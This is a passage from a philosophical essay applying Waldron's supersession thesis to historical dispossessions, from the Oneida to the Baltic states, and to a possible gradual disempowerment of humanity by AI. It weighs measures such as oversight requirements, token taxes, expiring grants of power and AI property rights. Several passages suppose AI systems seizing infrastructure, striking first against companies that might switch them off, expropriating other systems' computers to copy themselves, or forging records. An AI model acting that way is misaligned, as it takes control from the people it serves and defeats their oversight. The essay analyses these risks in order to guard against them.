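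The Oneida regained some authority in another way. The Supreme Court had pointed out that the federal government can take land into trust for a tribe after considering the effects on its neighbours. The tribe reached an agreement with the state and two counties in 2013, and the next year the federal government took about 13,000 acres into trust, which freed this land from local property tax and most local regulation. The tribe could therefore govern itself on scattered plots once the parties had negotiated the details.

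### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania got back almost everything they had lost. The Soviet Union occupied them in June 1940, staged elections in which only approved candidates could stand, and annexed them in August. The American diplomat Sumner Welles condemned the takeover in a statement on 23 July. The United States never recognised the annexation and continued to accredit diplomats from the former governments for 51 years. Britain acknowledged that the Soviet Union controlled the three countries but did not accept that it had any right to do so.

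Other countries were less steadfast. Sweden recognised the annexation, and so did Australia in 1974, though it reversed this the next year. In the late 1960s Britain used gold that the Baltic central banks had deposited in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. It gave the restored states an equal amount in the early 1990s.

For decades non-recognition made little difference to life under Soviet rule. It mattered when Soviet power weakened, because the Baltic states could claim to be resuming their old independence rather than having to establish a new right to leave. The people making this claim also had power of their own. In August 1989 perhaps two million of them, about a quarter of the population, joined hands in a line across all three countries.

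By then, Soviet rule had brought in many workers and soldiers from elsewhere, while war, deportation and flight had removed many of the original inhabitants. Estonians fell from about 88 per cent of Estonia's population in 1934 to 62 per cent in 1989, and Latvians from about three-quarters of Latvia's to 52 per cent. Lithuania changed less. Many of the newcomers and their children had lived in the Baltic states for decades or been born there, so by Waldron's reasoning they had a strong claim to stay. But this was no reason for Moscow to keep governing the three countries. In referendums in March 1991, in which Soviet-era arrivals could vote, about three-quarters of voters in both Estonia and Latvia supported independence. Moscow recognised all three states that September, after a failed coup had left the Soviet government close to collapse.

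The restored governments returned many farms and houses to their pre-war owners or the owners' heirs, sometimes with tenants still living in them. Most of the newcomers stayed, but Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the occupation and to their descendants, on the argument that the old states had never ended. This initially left roughly a third of Estonia's residents, and nearly as large a share of Latvia's, without citizenship. Lithuania had far fewer newcomers and offered citizenship to nearly everyone.

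If Waldron is right that people who end up living side by side must share on fair terms, Lithuania's policy was the better one. The Estonian and Latvian policies show the risk of restoring human government exactly as it was, since the old list of members may leave out people who now have to live under that government's laws.

Some losses have not been reversed. Moscow had transferred about 5 per cent of Estonia's pre-war territory to Russia, and Estonia has not regained it. Lithuania passed a law in 2000 to seek compensation for the occupation, but Russia has refused to pay.

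### Years or circumstances?

| Claimants | Years from loss to main outcome | Changes in population and use | What they sought | What they got | What kept the claim alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngai Tahu | 134 to 154 | Farms and cities; a far larger population | Redress, including land | Money, some land and an apology | Petitions in every generation |
| Sioux | 103 | Mines and towns, but also a large public forest | The Black Hills | Money, which they refused | Lawsuits and the refusal itself |
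| Oneida | 200 | Farms and towns; almost all residents non-Indian | Authority over land they had bought back | Nothing from the Court; some authority later by agreement | Lawsuits and buying land |
| Baltic states | 51 | Soviet industry; heavy immigration to Estonia and Latvia | Independence | Independence and most of their territory | Non-recognition and mass protest |

The claimants who waited the shortest time got the most back, and those who waited longest did worst in court. It's hard to tell from these cases whether the delay itself or changed circumstances made the difference, because circumstances usually change more over 200 years than over 50. So the cases don't clearly count against Waldron's view that years don't matter in themselves.

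The Sioux and Ngai Tahu are more useful to compare, because the older claim did better. Ngai Tahu had waited at least 30 years longer and their island had changed at least as much, yet they recovered some land and the Sioux recovered none. The age of the claims can't explain this, and neither can changes in population, since nobody lives in most of the Black Hills forest. The available remedies did differ, as New Zealand's government negotiated over land, cash and an apology together, whereas the Claims Commission could offer only money.

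Circumstances better explain who regained authority. People who wanted independence were a majority in each Baltic country, while the Oneida were a tiny minority around Sherrill. If immigration to Latvia had continued at the same rate for another fifty years, Latvians might have been too few to win a referendum, and outside governments might have been less willing to support them. That outcome would fit Waldron's view that population matters, but it would also have rewarded Moscow for moving people there. A disempowered humanity could be outnumbered much sooner if AI systems multiplied quickly and could vote.

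Public institutions were more willing to give the Sioux money than land, and Ngai Tahu received much less land than they had lost. Money is easier to give because taxpayers share the cost and nobody has to move. A government can also say that a payment settles the matter, which is why the Sioux won't take it. But the Baltic states regained authority and land without any money from Moscow, and the Cayuga lost a monetary award that wouldn't have forced anyone to move. A wrongdoer's concessions seem to depend on what it can no longer keep as well as on what is easiest to give. Moscow was losing control of the Baltic states, so keeping them would have been far harder than letting them go.

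All four claims are famous partly because people kept pursuing them. Peoples who died out, merged with their conquerors or gave up left fewer lawsuits to study, so famous cases probably make old claims look more durable than they are. Courts apply the law of their own country, which may be unjust. The Supreme Court could rule on Sherrill's taxes without deciding who should govern central New York, and the Sioux award reflects what Congress had allowed judges to consider.

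Each of these peoples also had someone to appeal to. Ngai Tahu could persuade other New Zealanders, who elected the Parliament that passed the settlement. The Sioux found members of Congress willing to reopen a case the tribe had lost, and the Baltic states had diplomats in Washington. If only some countries lost control to AI systems, the rest could refuse to recognise the new rulers, as the United States did in 1940. If every country lost control, no human government could do this, and people would have to persuade the AI systems or whoever still had influence over them.

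## Does the prospect of fading strengthen the case for acting early?

The Sioux and the Oneida went to court over land that others had taken generations before. People who fear a gradual disempowerment can still try to prevent it. If they fail and Waldron is right, their claim to restoration might fade. That prospect may be a reason to act sooner, but it may also encourage anyone who hopes to take control and keep it.

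### A reward for holding on

The most common objection to the supersession thesis is that it creates a moral hazard by rewarding anyone who can hold on to what they take. An AI-run company that seized a town's power station could defeat the town's claim to it just by running it until enough people depended on the new arrangement.

Waldron answered this objection in 2004, writing about Israeli settlements still under construction. He observed that both sides were already acting on something like the prospect of supersession. Settlers looked forward to the settlements becoming more legitimate with time, and their opponents hurried because they feared this.

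Waldron replies that the thesis doesn't justify taking anything or weaken the duty to stop or reverse a fresh wrong. He adds that most settlers don't think they are doing wrong, so they have no use for a theory about how wrongs lapse. The same is probably true of most companies that replace people with AI. But a company's lawyers could still argue both that it did nothing wrong and that, if it did, the wrong has lapsed.

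The prospect of supersession may strengthen the case for stopping a wrong now. Waldron argues that victims who can foresee it may suffer additional despair, which makes the injustice worse. This would apply to only some victims of a gradual disempowerment, because many people might not notice what was happening. A simpler reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, is that a wrong people can reverse at any time usually takes less from its victims than one that will soon be beyond remedy.

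Someone might still want to deny the thesis in public so that nobody is tempted to rely on it. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter murderers. If group F's people are now entitled to drink at G's waterhole, driving them away as a lesson to other groups would be unjust, and he rejects using one injustice to prevent another. In a footnote he concedes that this reply assumes that the demands of justice are fixed. If people may adjust principles of justice to get a better system overall, incentives can count.

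Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore explore that possibility. They accept that any plausible theory of justice may create some moral hazard once people know about it. But they suggest that if a theory is meant to guide behaviour in public life, its incentives can still make it better or worse than the alternatives.

Waldron is right about emergencies, since nobody should let children die of thirst to discourage future raids. But he assumes that people already know what justice requires in the new situation, and often they don't. When F's waterhole falls from 5,000 litres a day to 4,000, reasonable people disagree about whether F may take 500 litres from G or nothing. A rule that gives F nothing would reward raids less and leave nobody thirsty, so incentives seem a fair way to choose between the two answers.

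Treating superseded claims as dormant where possible would also weaken the incentive to take, because a taker who must leave when circumstances change back gains less than one who may stay for good. In 2015 the political philosopher Margaret Moore tried to reduce this incentive in another way, by designing institutions that would change what settlers could legitimately expect. Waligore objected that her approach still favoured settlers' expectations over those of the people they had displaced.

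Adverse possession raises a similar problem in law. Under this rule, a squatter who occupies land for long enough can defeat the owner's title. People who think this turns thieves into owners tend to want restrictions on deliberate squatting. A similar restriction could deny the benefits of supersession to AI systems that had knowingly taken control, while still protecting patients in AI-run hospitals.

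Waldron's later view that wrongdoers still owe compensation also reduces the hazard, at least in theory. In the earlier example, a company that kept a station worth 1,000 owed 6,867 after a century. But a large debt might not deter rulers who controlled the courts, because they might not expect to pay it.

### The argument for early action

Waldron's replies concern settlements, and he doesn't apply them to humanity. They suggest an argument along these lines:

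1. A gradual disempowerment that wrongs people may be under way or may begin soon.
2. If it continues, changes in circumstances will weaken people's claim to restoration.
3. Those changes may come before people have recovered what they lost.
4. It would be bad for people if their claim weakened in this way.
5. People can prevent this now at a reasonable cost and without committing a comparable wrong.
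6. So people have a reason to act early, in addition to the ordinary reasons for stopping a wrong.

People might be giving up influence through fair sales, which create no claim to restitution, so showing that they are losing influence doesn't establish that they have a claim. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a gradual disempowerment is under way, and a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it involves serious wrongs. The chance that people have a claim to protect is then only 30 per cent. It may also be hard to tell whether a disempowerment is under way, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide a relative disempowerment.

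Some parts of humanity's claim would probably fade faster than others, since a claim to a say over the laws one lives under is more durable than a claim to energy or to running complicated services. The argument for acting early is therefore that humanity would probably lose part of its claim by waiting, though not all of it.

When supersession weakens people's claim to restoration, their loss of control can still be regrettable, even if the situation is now just and they aren't being wronged. A surgeon may be right to amputate an infected leg, but the patient still loses the leg, which is a good reason to treat the infection before it spreads. Similarly, it may one day be right to leave AI systems in charge of the power grid because millions of people would die in a handover, but people would have been better off if they had never had to accept this.

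People not yet born would bear much of the loss, though it may be hard to call it a loss to them. Truccone-Borgogno discusses a view on which people have rights only once they exist. On that view, if circumstances have already changed by the time someone is born, a right she would otherwise have had may never arise. A woman born after supersession could not complain that anyone had taken her claim to the power grid. The people best placed to protect that claim would have been those alive before she was born, and they would have had to act without any complaint from her.

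Whether people can do anything useful is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Early action could still be worthwhile, but any estimate of its benefits should allow for a good chance of failure.

### How soon could the claim fade?

People who judge by colonial history may overestimate how much time they have. Waldron's thesis depends on circumstances rather than elapsed time, so what took a century and a half in New Zealand could happen much faster elsewhere. By 2004 the country's population was about twenty times what it had been in 1840, having doubled roughly every 38 years. If the number of AI systems that an economy relied on doubled every year, that number would grow twentyfold in a little over four years.

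*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal data that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, shared with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its central estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

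Doubling overall progress may require a much greater speed-up in the research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers may be working as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is roughly right, calendar time is already a poor measure of how much can change, at least in AI research.

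But even if research speeds up, society may change more slowly, because hospitals have to buy AI systems, regulators have to approve them, and patients have to accept them. AI is also improving unevenly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Governing requires a lot of judgement, so people may keep the ability to govern, and the claim that goes with it, for longer than the progress in coding suggests.

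The causes of supersession would also work at different speeds. People could come to rely on AI-run services within a few years. Skills last longer because trained people remain, but they can start to decline before anyone loses a job, because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people and companies have less incentive to invest in skills that AI may later replace. Attachment to self-government could last longest, since someone who first voted at 18 in 2024 might still be alive in 2096.

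This matters because the faster changes would often be easier to reverse. If people depended on AI-run hospitals, their claim to run the hospitals would be dormant until they had trained enough staff. The exception is creating AI systems with needs of their own, if such systems are possible. Their numbers could grow very quickly, and nobody could later undo their arrival without harming them. So if AI systems can have well-being, creating many of them could weaken humanity's claim soon and permanently.

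### Losing the power and losing the right

People already have a practical reason to act early, because they may lose the means to correct a loss of influence. So it may seem unnecessary to worry about whether their right to correct it would also fade.

*Last Opportunities*, an article on climate change and human rights, treats the practical reason for acting early as a matter of rights. Present emissions can make a rise in sea level unavoidable centuries before it happens, so anyone who wants to protect future people from it has to act before it becomes unavoidable, perhaps long before those people are born. In this example, future people keep their right to protection even after the opportunity to protect them has passed. If supersession occurred, the right itself could also be lost.

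The moral reason for acting early matters most if people keep the power to reverse the process. Suppose a government lets AI systems run its ministries but keeps a reliable way to switch them off. This removes the practical reason to hurry, since people can take back control later. But after thirty years, switching the systems off might kill hospital patients or harm AI systems that have well-being, so people might no longer be entitled to do it even though they still could.

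Fading also matters if people lose power to rulers who care about justice. Suppose that after fifty years people have a 5 per cent chance of regaining control by their own efforts, and that there is a separate 20 per cent chance that those in charge would return it if justice required them to. Together these give a 24 per cent chance of restoration. If the claim has lapsed, justice no longer requires a return, and only the 5 per cent chance is left. Even that chance might not help, because taking it could wrong people who had come to depend on the new order.

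If people had no power and their rulers cared nothing for justice, a valid claim would bring them no practical benefit. In this worst scenario, the moral reason for acting early therefore adds little to the practical one. It adds more in milder scenarios, where someone can still restore human control and needs to know whether doing so would be right.

### What early action is worth

The argument depends on how likely the danger is. As an invented example, suppose humanity's claim is worth 100 to people, and its worth would fall to 40 if a wrongful dispossession ran its course. Protecting the claim now means giving up 10, whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

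If there is a 30 per cent chance that such a dispossession is under way, early action avoids an expected loss of 18 (30 per cent of 60), which is more than it costs. At a 10 per cent chance, it avoids an expected loss of only 6, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is a chance of about 17 per cent.

This assumes that early action always works. If it works half the time, the expected saving at a 30 per cent chance is 9, and the action is no longer quite worth taking. The loss of 60 may also be too high. Harrison argues that reparation can survive when restitution doesn't. If the claim lost only 40 in value for that reason, early action that always worked would have an expected saving of 12 at a 30 per cent chance and 4 at a 10 per cent chance.

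People could also wait for better evidence. Suppose they will know for certain in five years whether a dispossession is under way. If it is, the claim will have fallen to 80 by then, and protecting what is left will cost 25. The expected cost of each policy, counting both spending and losses, is as follows.

| Policy | At a 10 per cent chance | At a 30 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
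| Wait five years, then act if necessary | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Never act | 6 | 18 |

Waiting is the best policy at a 10 per cent chance and acting now is the best at 30 per cent, with acting now becoming better at about 22 per cent. But if circumstances changed so quickly that the claim had fallen to 45 before anyone could be sure, late action would save only 5 while causing a loss of 25, and nobody would have reason to take it. The choice would then be between acting now and never acting. Acting now would be worthwhile at any chance above 17 per cent, so rapid change makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

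Waldron would not accept this as an account of the duty to stop injustice. He holds that people should not act unjustly and that others should stop anyone who tries. Others may not set the victims' claim aside because meeting it is burdensome. A police officer who sees a burglary shouldn't work out whether the stolen goods are worth more than the time it takes to intervene. On his view, if people knew that a company was defrauding towns of their power stations, they should stop it even if the burdens of doing so slightly outweighed the benefits.

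His view allows calculation when people don't know whether there is any injustice to stop. The same police force must compare costs and chances when it decides how many officers to send on patrol. The figures are best used to guide precautions of this kind, and should not be used to decide whether to tolerate a wrong that people have already identified.

### The case against haste

False alarms are likely, because even people with good access to the evidence disagree about what it shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. That threshold concerned one company's research, and it would be much harder to tell when a whole civilisation had begun to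 lose control. If governments raised the alarm too often, people might ignore them when the danger was real.

Early action can also deprive people of AI's benefits. If a country keeps AI out of its hospitals for ten years to preserve human skills, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. No later policy can restore their lives, so delay can do irreversible harm, as disempowerment might. People in poor countries, where doctors are scarce, might lose the most.

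Attempts to protect humanity's claim could also be unjust. If a government cancelled every sale of a power station to an AI-run company, it would take property from shareholders who had bought it fairly and money from towns that had wanted to sell. A government with emergency powers over all advanced AI might be hard to remove, and most people would have lost influence to a few officials instead of to machines. If some AI systems have well-being, permanently shutting them down as a precaution could be a grave wrong, especially if they had taken nothing from anyone.

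Waldron refuses to use injustice as a means, so he rejects punishing the innocent to deter future takers. The same principle rules out wronging innocent AI systems or their users to keep humanity's claim strong. Even people with a good historical complaint have to consider those who would suffer from putting it right. For example, he says that any attempt to drive Jewish Israelis out of Israel now would be catastrophically unjust, even if one believes that the state's founding was a wrong, because they have nowhere else to go.

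But this is also an argument for acting before anyone's needs are at stake. While F has plenty of water, G may fence its waterhole, and F can't complain that the fence keeps it from coming to depend on G's water. Once a drought has left F's people thirsty, building the same fence would be wrong. Likewise, a town wrongs nobody by keeping its power station instead of handing it to AI systems, and a developer leaves no existing system worse off by not creating a million AI systems with needs. If the station is handed over and the systems are created, taking back the station or shutting down the systems thirty years later could do serious harm.

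## What early measures would protect humanity's claim?

People could protect their claim by handing less influence to AI, or by handing it over on terms that let them take it back. Most published proposals aim to stop people losing control and don't discuss whether the right to control could lapse. Judging how well each proposal would guard against such a lapse means extending Waldron's argument further than he has.

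### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers and governments to track how much influence people still have. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of large companies' decisions, how much popular culture AI produces, and how big a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces. Such figures could give earlier warning of disempowerment. If people asked in 2100 for the powers they had held in 2026, a yearly record would also help show what those powers were and when people lost them.

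Measurement alone won't stop a claim from fading. The paper also suggests limits, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important fields. These limits would mainly slow the loss of human skill, and so weaken any later argument that people can no longer govern.

Oversight protects skill only if it involves real work. Suppose a benefits official approves 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. She has less than a minute for each, and after a few years she may not be able to tell a good decision from a bad one. If she instead spent the day deciding ten cases herself before seeing the AI's answers, she would have 48 minutes for each. The other 490 decisions would go out unchecked, but she would still be able to do the job, and she might notice if the AI's answers began to go wrong.

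### Taxing AI use

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, which AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills. Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so Argentina could tax the use of an American model.

The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens. If a count was unreliable, tax officials would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Only inspection would work today, and it is the hardest method to pass into law because AI companies guard their designs. Firms that run a downloaded model on their own computers could avoid the tax.

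A modest tax on AI wouldn't keep many people in work. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and an AI system does the same job for $5,000, a 10 per cent tax raises the AI's price to only $5,500. The revenue could do more for humanity's claim, for example by paying to train the engineers and auditors people would need to take services back.

A tax on AI could also speed up the political loss while it softened the economic one, because a state funded by AI taxes would need its citizens as little as oil states need theirs. One remedy, which some economists have proposed for oil revenue, is to pay the money to citizens and then tax them, so that the government again depends on people for its income. This would be much easier to pass while politicians still need voters, which is a good reason to pass it early.

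The tax might also raise less as people bought a smaller share of AI services, since it applies only to final sales. A 10 per cent tax on people's purchases raises $6 if they buy $60 of every $100 of AI services, but only 50 cents if they buy $5 worth. The paper considers only the period when people are still the main consumers.

Shares in AI companies would protect humanity's claim better than a tax. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, an August opinion piece by Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. But a tax gives people an income only while the law lasts, and a parliament can repeal it without taking away anything they own. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put that stock in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would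 Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026).

Shares matter because people have no claim to restitution of wealth they never held. In the earlier energy example, humanity once held 100 units and AI systems expanded the supply to 1,000. If the public had owned half of the companies that built the extra 900 units, it would have title to 450 of them, and anyone who later seized the shares would dispossess people. But taking half of a company is itself a large transfer from its present owners. Nozick would call it unjust, and it might weaken the respect for property that people would want AI systems to learn.

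### Powers that expire

When a government hands a power to someone else, the arrangement usually continues until somebody ends it. A parliament could instead make every transfer of power to AI end on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it. This would keep settled expectations from forming. If a licence requires a power station to go back to the town in 2040, neither the operator nor its customers can reasonably plan on anything else. The date would also make a wrong easy to identify, because an operator that stayed on in 2041 without a vote would be keeping something it had agreed to return.

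Hong Kong shows that a fixed return date can hold despite large changes. In 1898 China leased the New Territories, which make up most of Hong Kong's land, to Britain for 99 years. The area's population grew from about 100,000 to about three million, and tower blocks replaced farms, but Britain still gave the territory back on time. Nobody had to leave, although hundreds of thousands of people chose to. The date affected expectations well in advance, and by the late 1970s investors were worrying about land leases that would run out in 1997. But China was strong enough to insist on the return, and neither government let the residents vote on it.

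An expiry date wouldn't stop people from becoming dependent on a service, so the date has to be paired with preparation. Under treaties signed in 1977, the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999 and to train Panamanians to run it. By the handover, Panamanians held more than 90% of the canal's jobs.

The country in the earlier example, which needed 400 grid engineers, could prepare in a similar way. To keep a reserve of 100 engineers, spread evenly over forty-year careers, it would need to train only five people every two years, a quarter of the usual number. If, as before, each engineer could train two apprentices in five years, the country would have more than 260 engineers after five years and over 700 after ten. An AI operator's contract could therefore require ten years' notice, and humanity's claim to run the grid would never be dormant for much longer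 than that.

Renewal votes can become a formality. When the United States Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set many of the new surveillance powers to expire in 2005. It later made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest until 2020. Voters who relied on AI advice might be told at each ten-year vote that taking back control was too dangerous. Regular practice at running things without AI would give them independent evidence. If people ran the power grid themselves for one week a year, everyone could see whether they still knew how.

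### Objections on the record

People who say nothing for long enough may seem to have abandoned their claim. Courts have held delay against the Oneida, while other states' refusal to recognise the Soviet annexation helped the Baltic countries. Mexico preserved its claim to the Chamizal through protest alone. In the 1860s the Rio Grande shifted south and left this Mexican tract of about 600 acres on the Texan side, where El Paso grew over it. The United States later argued that it had acquired the land through long, undisturbed possession, but in 1911 arbitrators rejected this because Mexico had kept protesting. They did not fault Mexico for protesting by letter instead of using force. The United States refused to accept the ruling and did not agree to return most of the tract until 1963, after which more than 5,000 residents had to move.

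A parliament could apply this lesson with little effort by stating, in any law that gave powers to AI, that using AI services never counts as agreeing to give up self-government. Otherwise, those in charge could cite the billions of people who used the services every day as evidence of consent. Later generations could repeat the objection at each renewal date, so that it didn't depend on statements from people long dead. They would need to keep their own copies of the records and check that each objector was human, since AI systems could forge records or invent millions of contented citizens.

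A record of people's objections would counter the argument that they had waived their claim or stopped caring about it. But it wouldn't help a patient who needed an AI-run hospital, or teach anyone to run one. And a petition that people copied out every ten years and otherwise ignored would be weak evidence that they still wanted to govern.

### A property system that AIs share

Some writers would protect people by giving AI systems a stake in the laws that people rely on. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that AIs that own property will be reluctant to take anyone else's. Assadi is chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI developers. As an example, he says the other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, and would win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they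 don't is that everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing.

In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans do useful work, while people who live off investments in 2100 might do none. AIs could then take the property of those who produce nothing and leave every productive owner secure. Assadi replies that AIs become obsolete too. A system useful today may be useless in a few years but still have savings, so it would not want a rule that useless owners lose everything. Even AIs that expected to stay ahead might hesitate, because weaker AIs that felt threatened could demand higher wages or stop work.

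This reply depends on AIs being unable to keep up by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded as well, and Filan answers that AIs would probably be much easier to improve. Filan also points out that an AI that seized weaker systems' computers could run more copies of itself on them, which makes robbery more tempting. One robbery could also set off others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate someone. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. Assadi hopes that the other AIs would stop it to protect the system.

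In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Under present law, AI systems belong to the companies that make them. A company has good reason to switch off a system whose goals differ from its own, so a capable system would have reason to strike first. With these rights, AIs could gain from trading with humans, which might give them less reason to strike.

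| What one side gets | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 20 | 120 |
| It attacks and the other side doesn't | 50 | 50 |
| The other side attacks and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Both attack | 10 | 10 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 10. If trade is worth an extra 100 over the years, a side that expects peace does better by keeping the peace. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so peace requires each to trust the other.

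People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AIs were better at every task, the AIs' time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do the less important tasks. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on people being able to sell their labor, because he expects AIs to respect the property of humans who do no work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case in an essay. He thinks that people's whole stake in the future depends on AIs accepting existing laws, contracts and taxes. He compares humans to pensioners. Americans who earn over $100,000 a year hand roughly a fifth of their income to old people they have never met, mostly because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. A reply below the essay objects that groups that lose all their economic power, such as European aristocrats, seem rarely, if ever, to keep their political power. Pensioners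 are a poor counterexample to this, because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to join them.

The reply matters more for humanity's claim than the debate about robbery does. Assadi, Salib and Goldstein are mainly trying to prevent violence, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require violence. AIs could respect every human's property rights while people lost all say over the future. In that case, a shared property system would have protected humanity's resources but not its authority, which is the larger part of the claim.

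### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Assadi accepts that the strong have sometimes taken everything, and his clearest case is British settlement in Tasmania. By his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. The settlers who arrived in the early 1800s found no government to bargain with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fights and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but thousands of people on the island today identify as Aboriginal. Some claims evidently survived even there, since the state parliament passed a law in 1995 returning twelve areas of land to the Aboriginal community.

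Assadi thinks Tasmania is a poor guide to AI because the technological gap was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan expects the gap between humans and AIs to become that large eventually. People's safety would then depend on AIs having joined the human legal system long before that point, which is why Assadi's argument requires AI to develop gradually. In January 2026 he put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent, though he called the available estimates extremely noisy.

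A shared legal system doesn't guarantee safety either. By 1830 the Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States, had treaties with the federal government, modern farms and a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia. Soldiers still drove them from their land a few years later. Assadi may be right that the removal was a blunder, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder, but that didn't protect the Cherokee.

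### Would owning property help AIs to keep what they took?

Property rights for AIs could weaken humanity's claim by giving AIs interests that courts would later have to protect. Ownership alone may not do this, since companies own property and nobody thinks they can suffer. But if AIs had well-being, their plans and expectations would come to depend on what they owned, as a settler family's do. They could also spend their wages to run more copies of themselves. If one AI could afford to double its numbers every year, there would be 1,024 copies after ten years, and each might have needs of its own.

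Letting AIs keep their wages could also help protect humanity's claim, because companies would have less reason to build them. Filan has asked whether such proposals amount to a hidden pause on AI development. Assadi replies that they would be a pause only if companies couldn't make AIs that willingly paid back their costs. In that case, fewer AIs with independent interests would exist to compete with humanity's claim.

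AIs that wanted secure property would also find it hard to use Waldron's thesis against humanity. Assadi's AIs need titles that remain valid even after changed circumstances have made the owner useless. They could hardly defend such titles while arguing that changed circumstances had cancelled humanity's. But they might prefer a rule that protects whatever each party currently holds, regardless of how that party acquired it. Such a rule would protect the property people still had but would not return what they had lost.

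The political scientist Burke Hendrix offers a better argument for returning it in *Context, Equality, and Aboriginal Compensation Claims* (2011). He notes that Waldron himself accepts historical compensation where a society does not redistribute widely. Hendrix argues that existing states don't do so and that people everywhere still inherit unequal fortunes. In one version of his 1992 essay, Waldron wrote that without a determination to do justice now, a state could resist Aboriginal claims only with "the shabby apparatus of the title deed and the police barricade". Hendrix considers the omission of this line from the better-known version a serious mistake.

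The same reasoning would apply under AI rule. Suppose that in 2130 courts still protect fortunes that AI companies made in 2030. A town that lost its power station to one of those companies by fraud that year could fairly ask why its title had expired when the company's had not. The rulers could answer only by redistributing everyone's old holdings, including their own, and then the town would get a fair share anyway. This is one of the few arguments that do not weaken with time, but it helps people with old titles more than people who never owned anything.

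A compromise would be to let AIs own money and shares but only lease land, energy and public powers. The money and shares would give them something to lose from lawlessness, and the leases would stop them from gaining permanent rights to the things people would be most likely to want back.

### What governments have adopted

Hardly any of these measures are law. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) finds that AI contributes little to American tax revenue, and that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, so current policy probably encourages automation more than it restrains it. Ramzanali's options include a token tax, public ownership and legal personhood for AI.

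*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that three members of the House of Representatives introduced in the summer. It would tax major AI companies on 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever raised more, and the rates would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as house-building and child care. Neither this bill nor the Sanders bill had passed by 1 September. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) attributes the push for such plans to progressives, so their prospects depend heavily on elections.

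The European Union has gone further on oversight. Its 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, though those duties do not apply yet. On property, some American states have moved away from what Assadi wants, with Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passing laws against treating AI as a legal person. These laws keep AIs from acquiring titles to property, but they don't stop the companies that own AIs from acquiring those titles.
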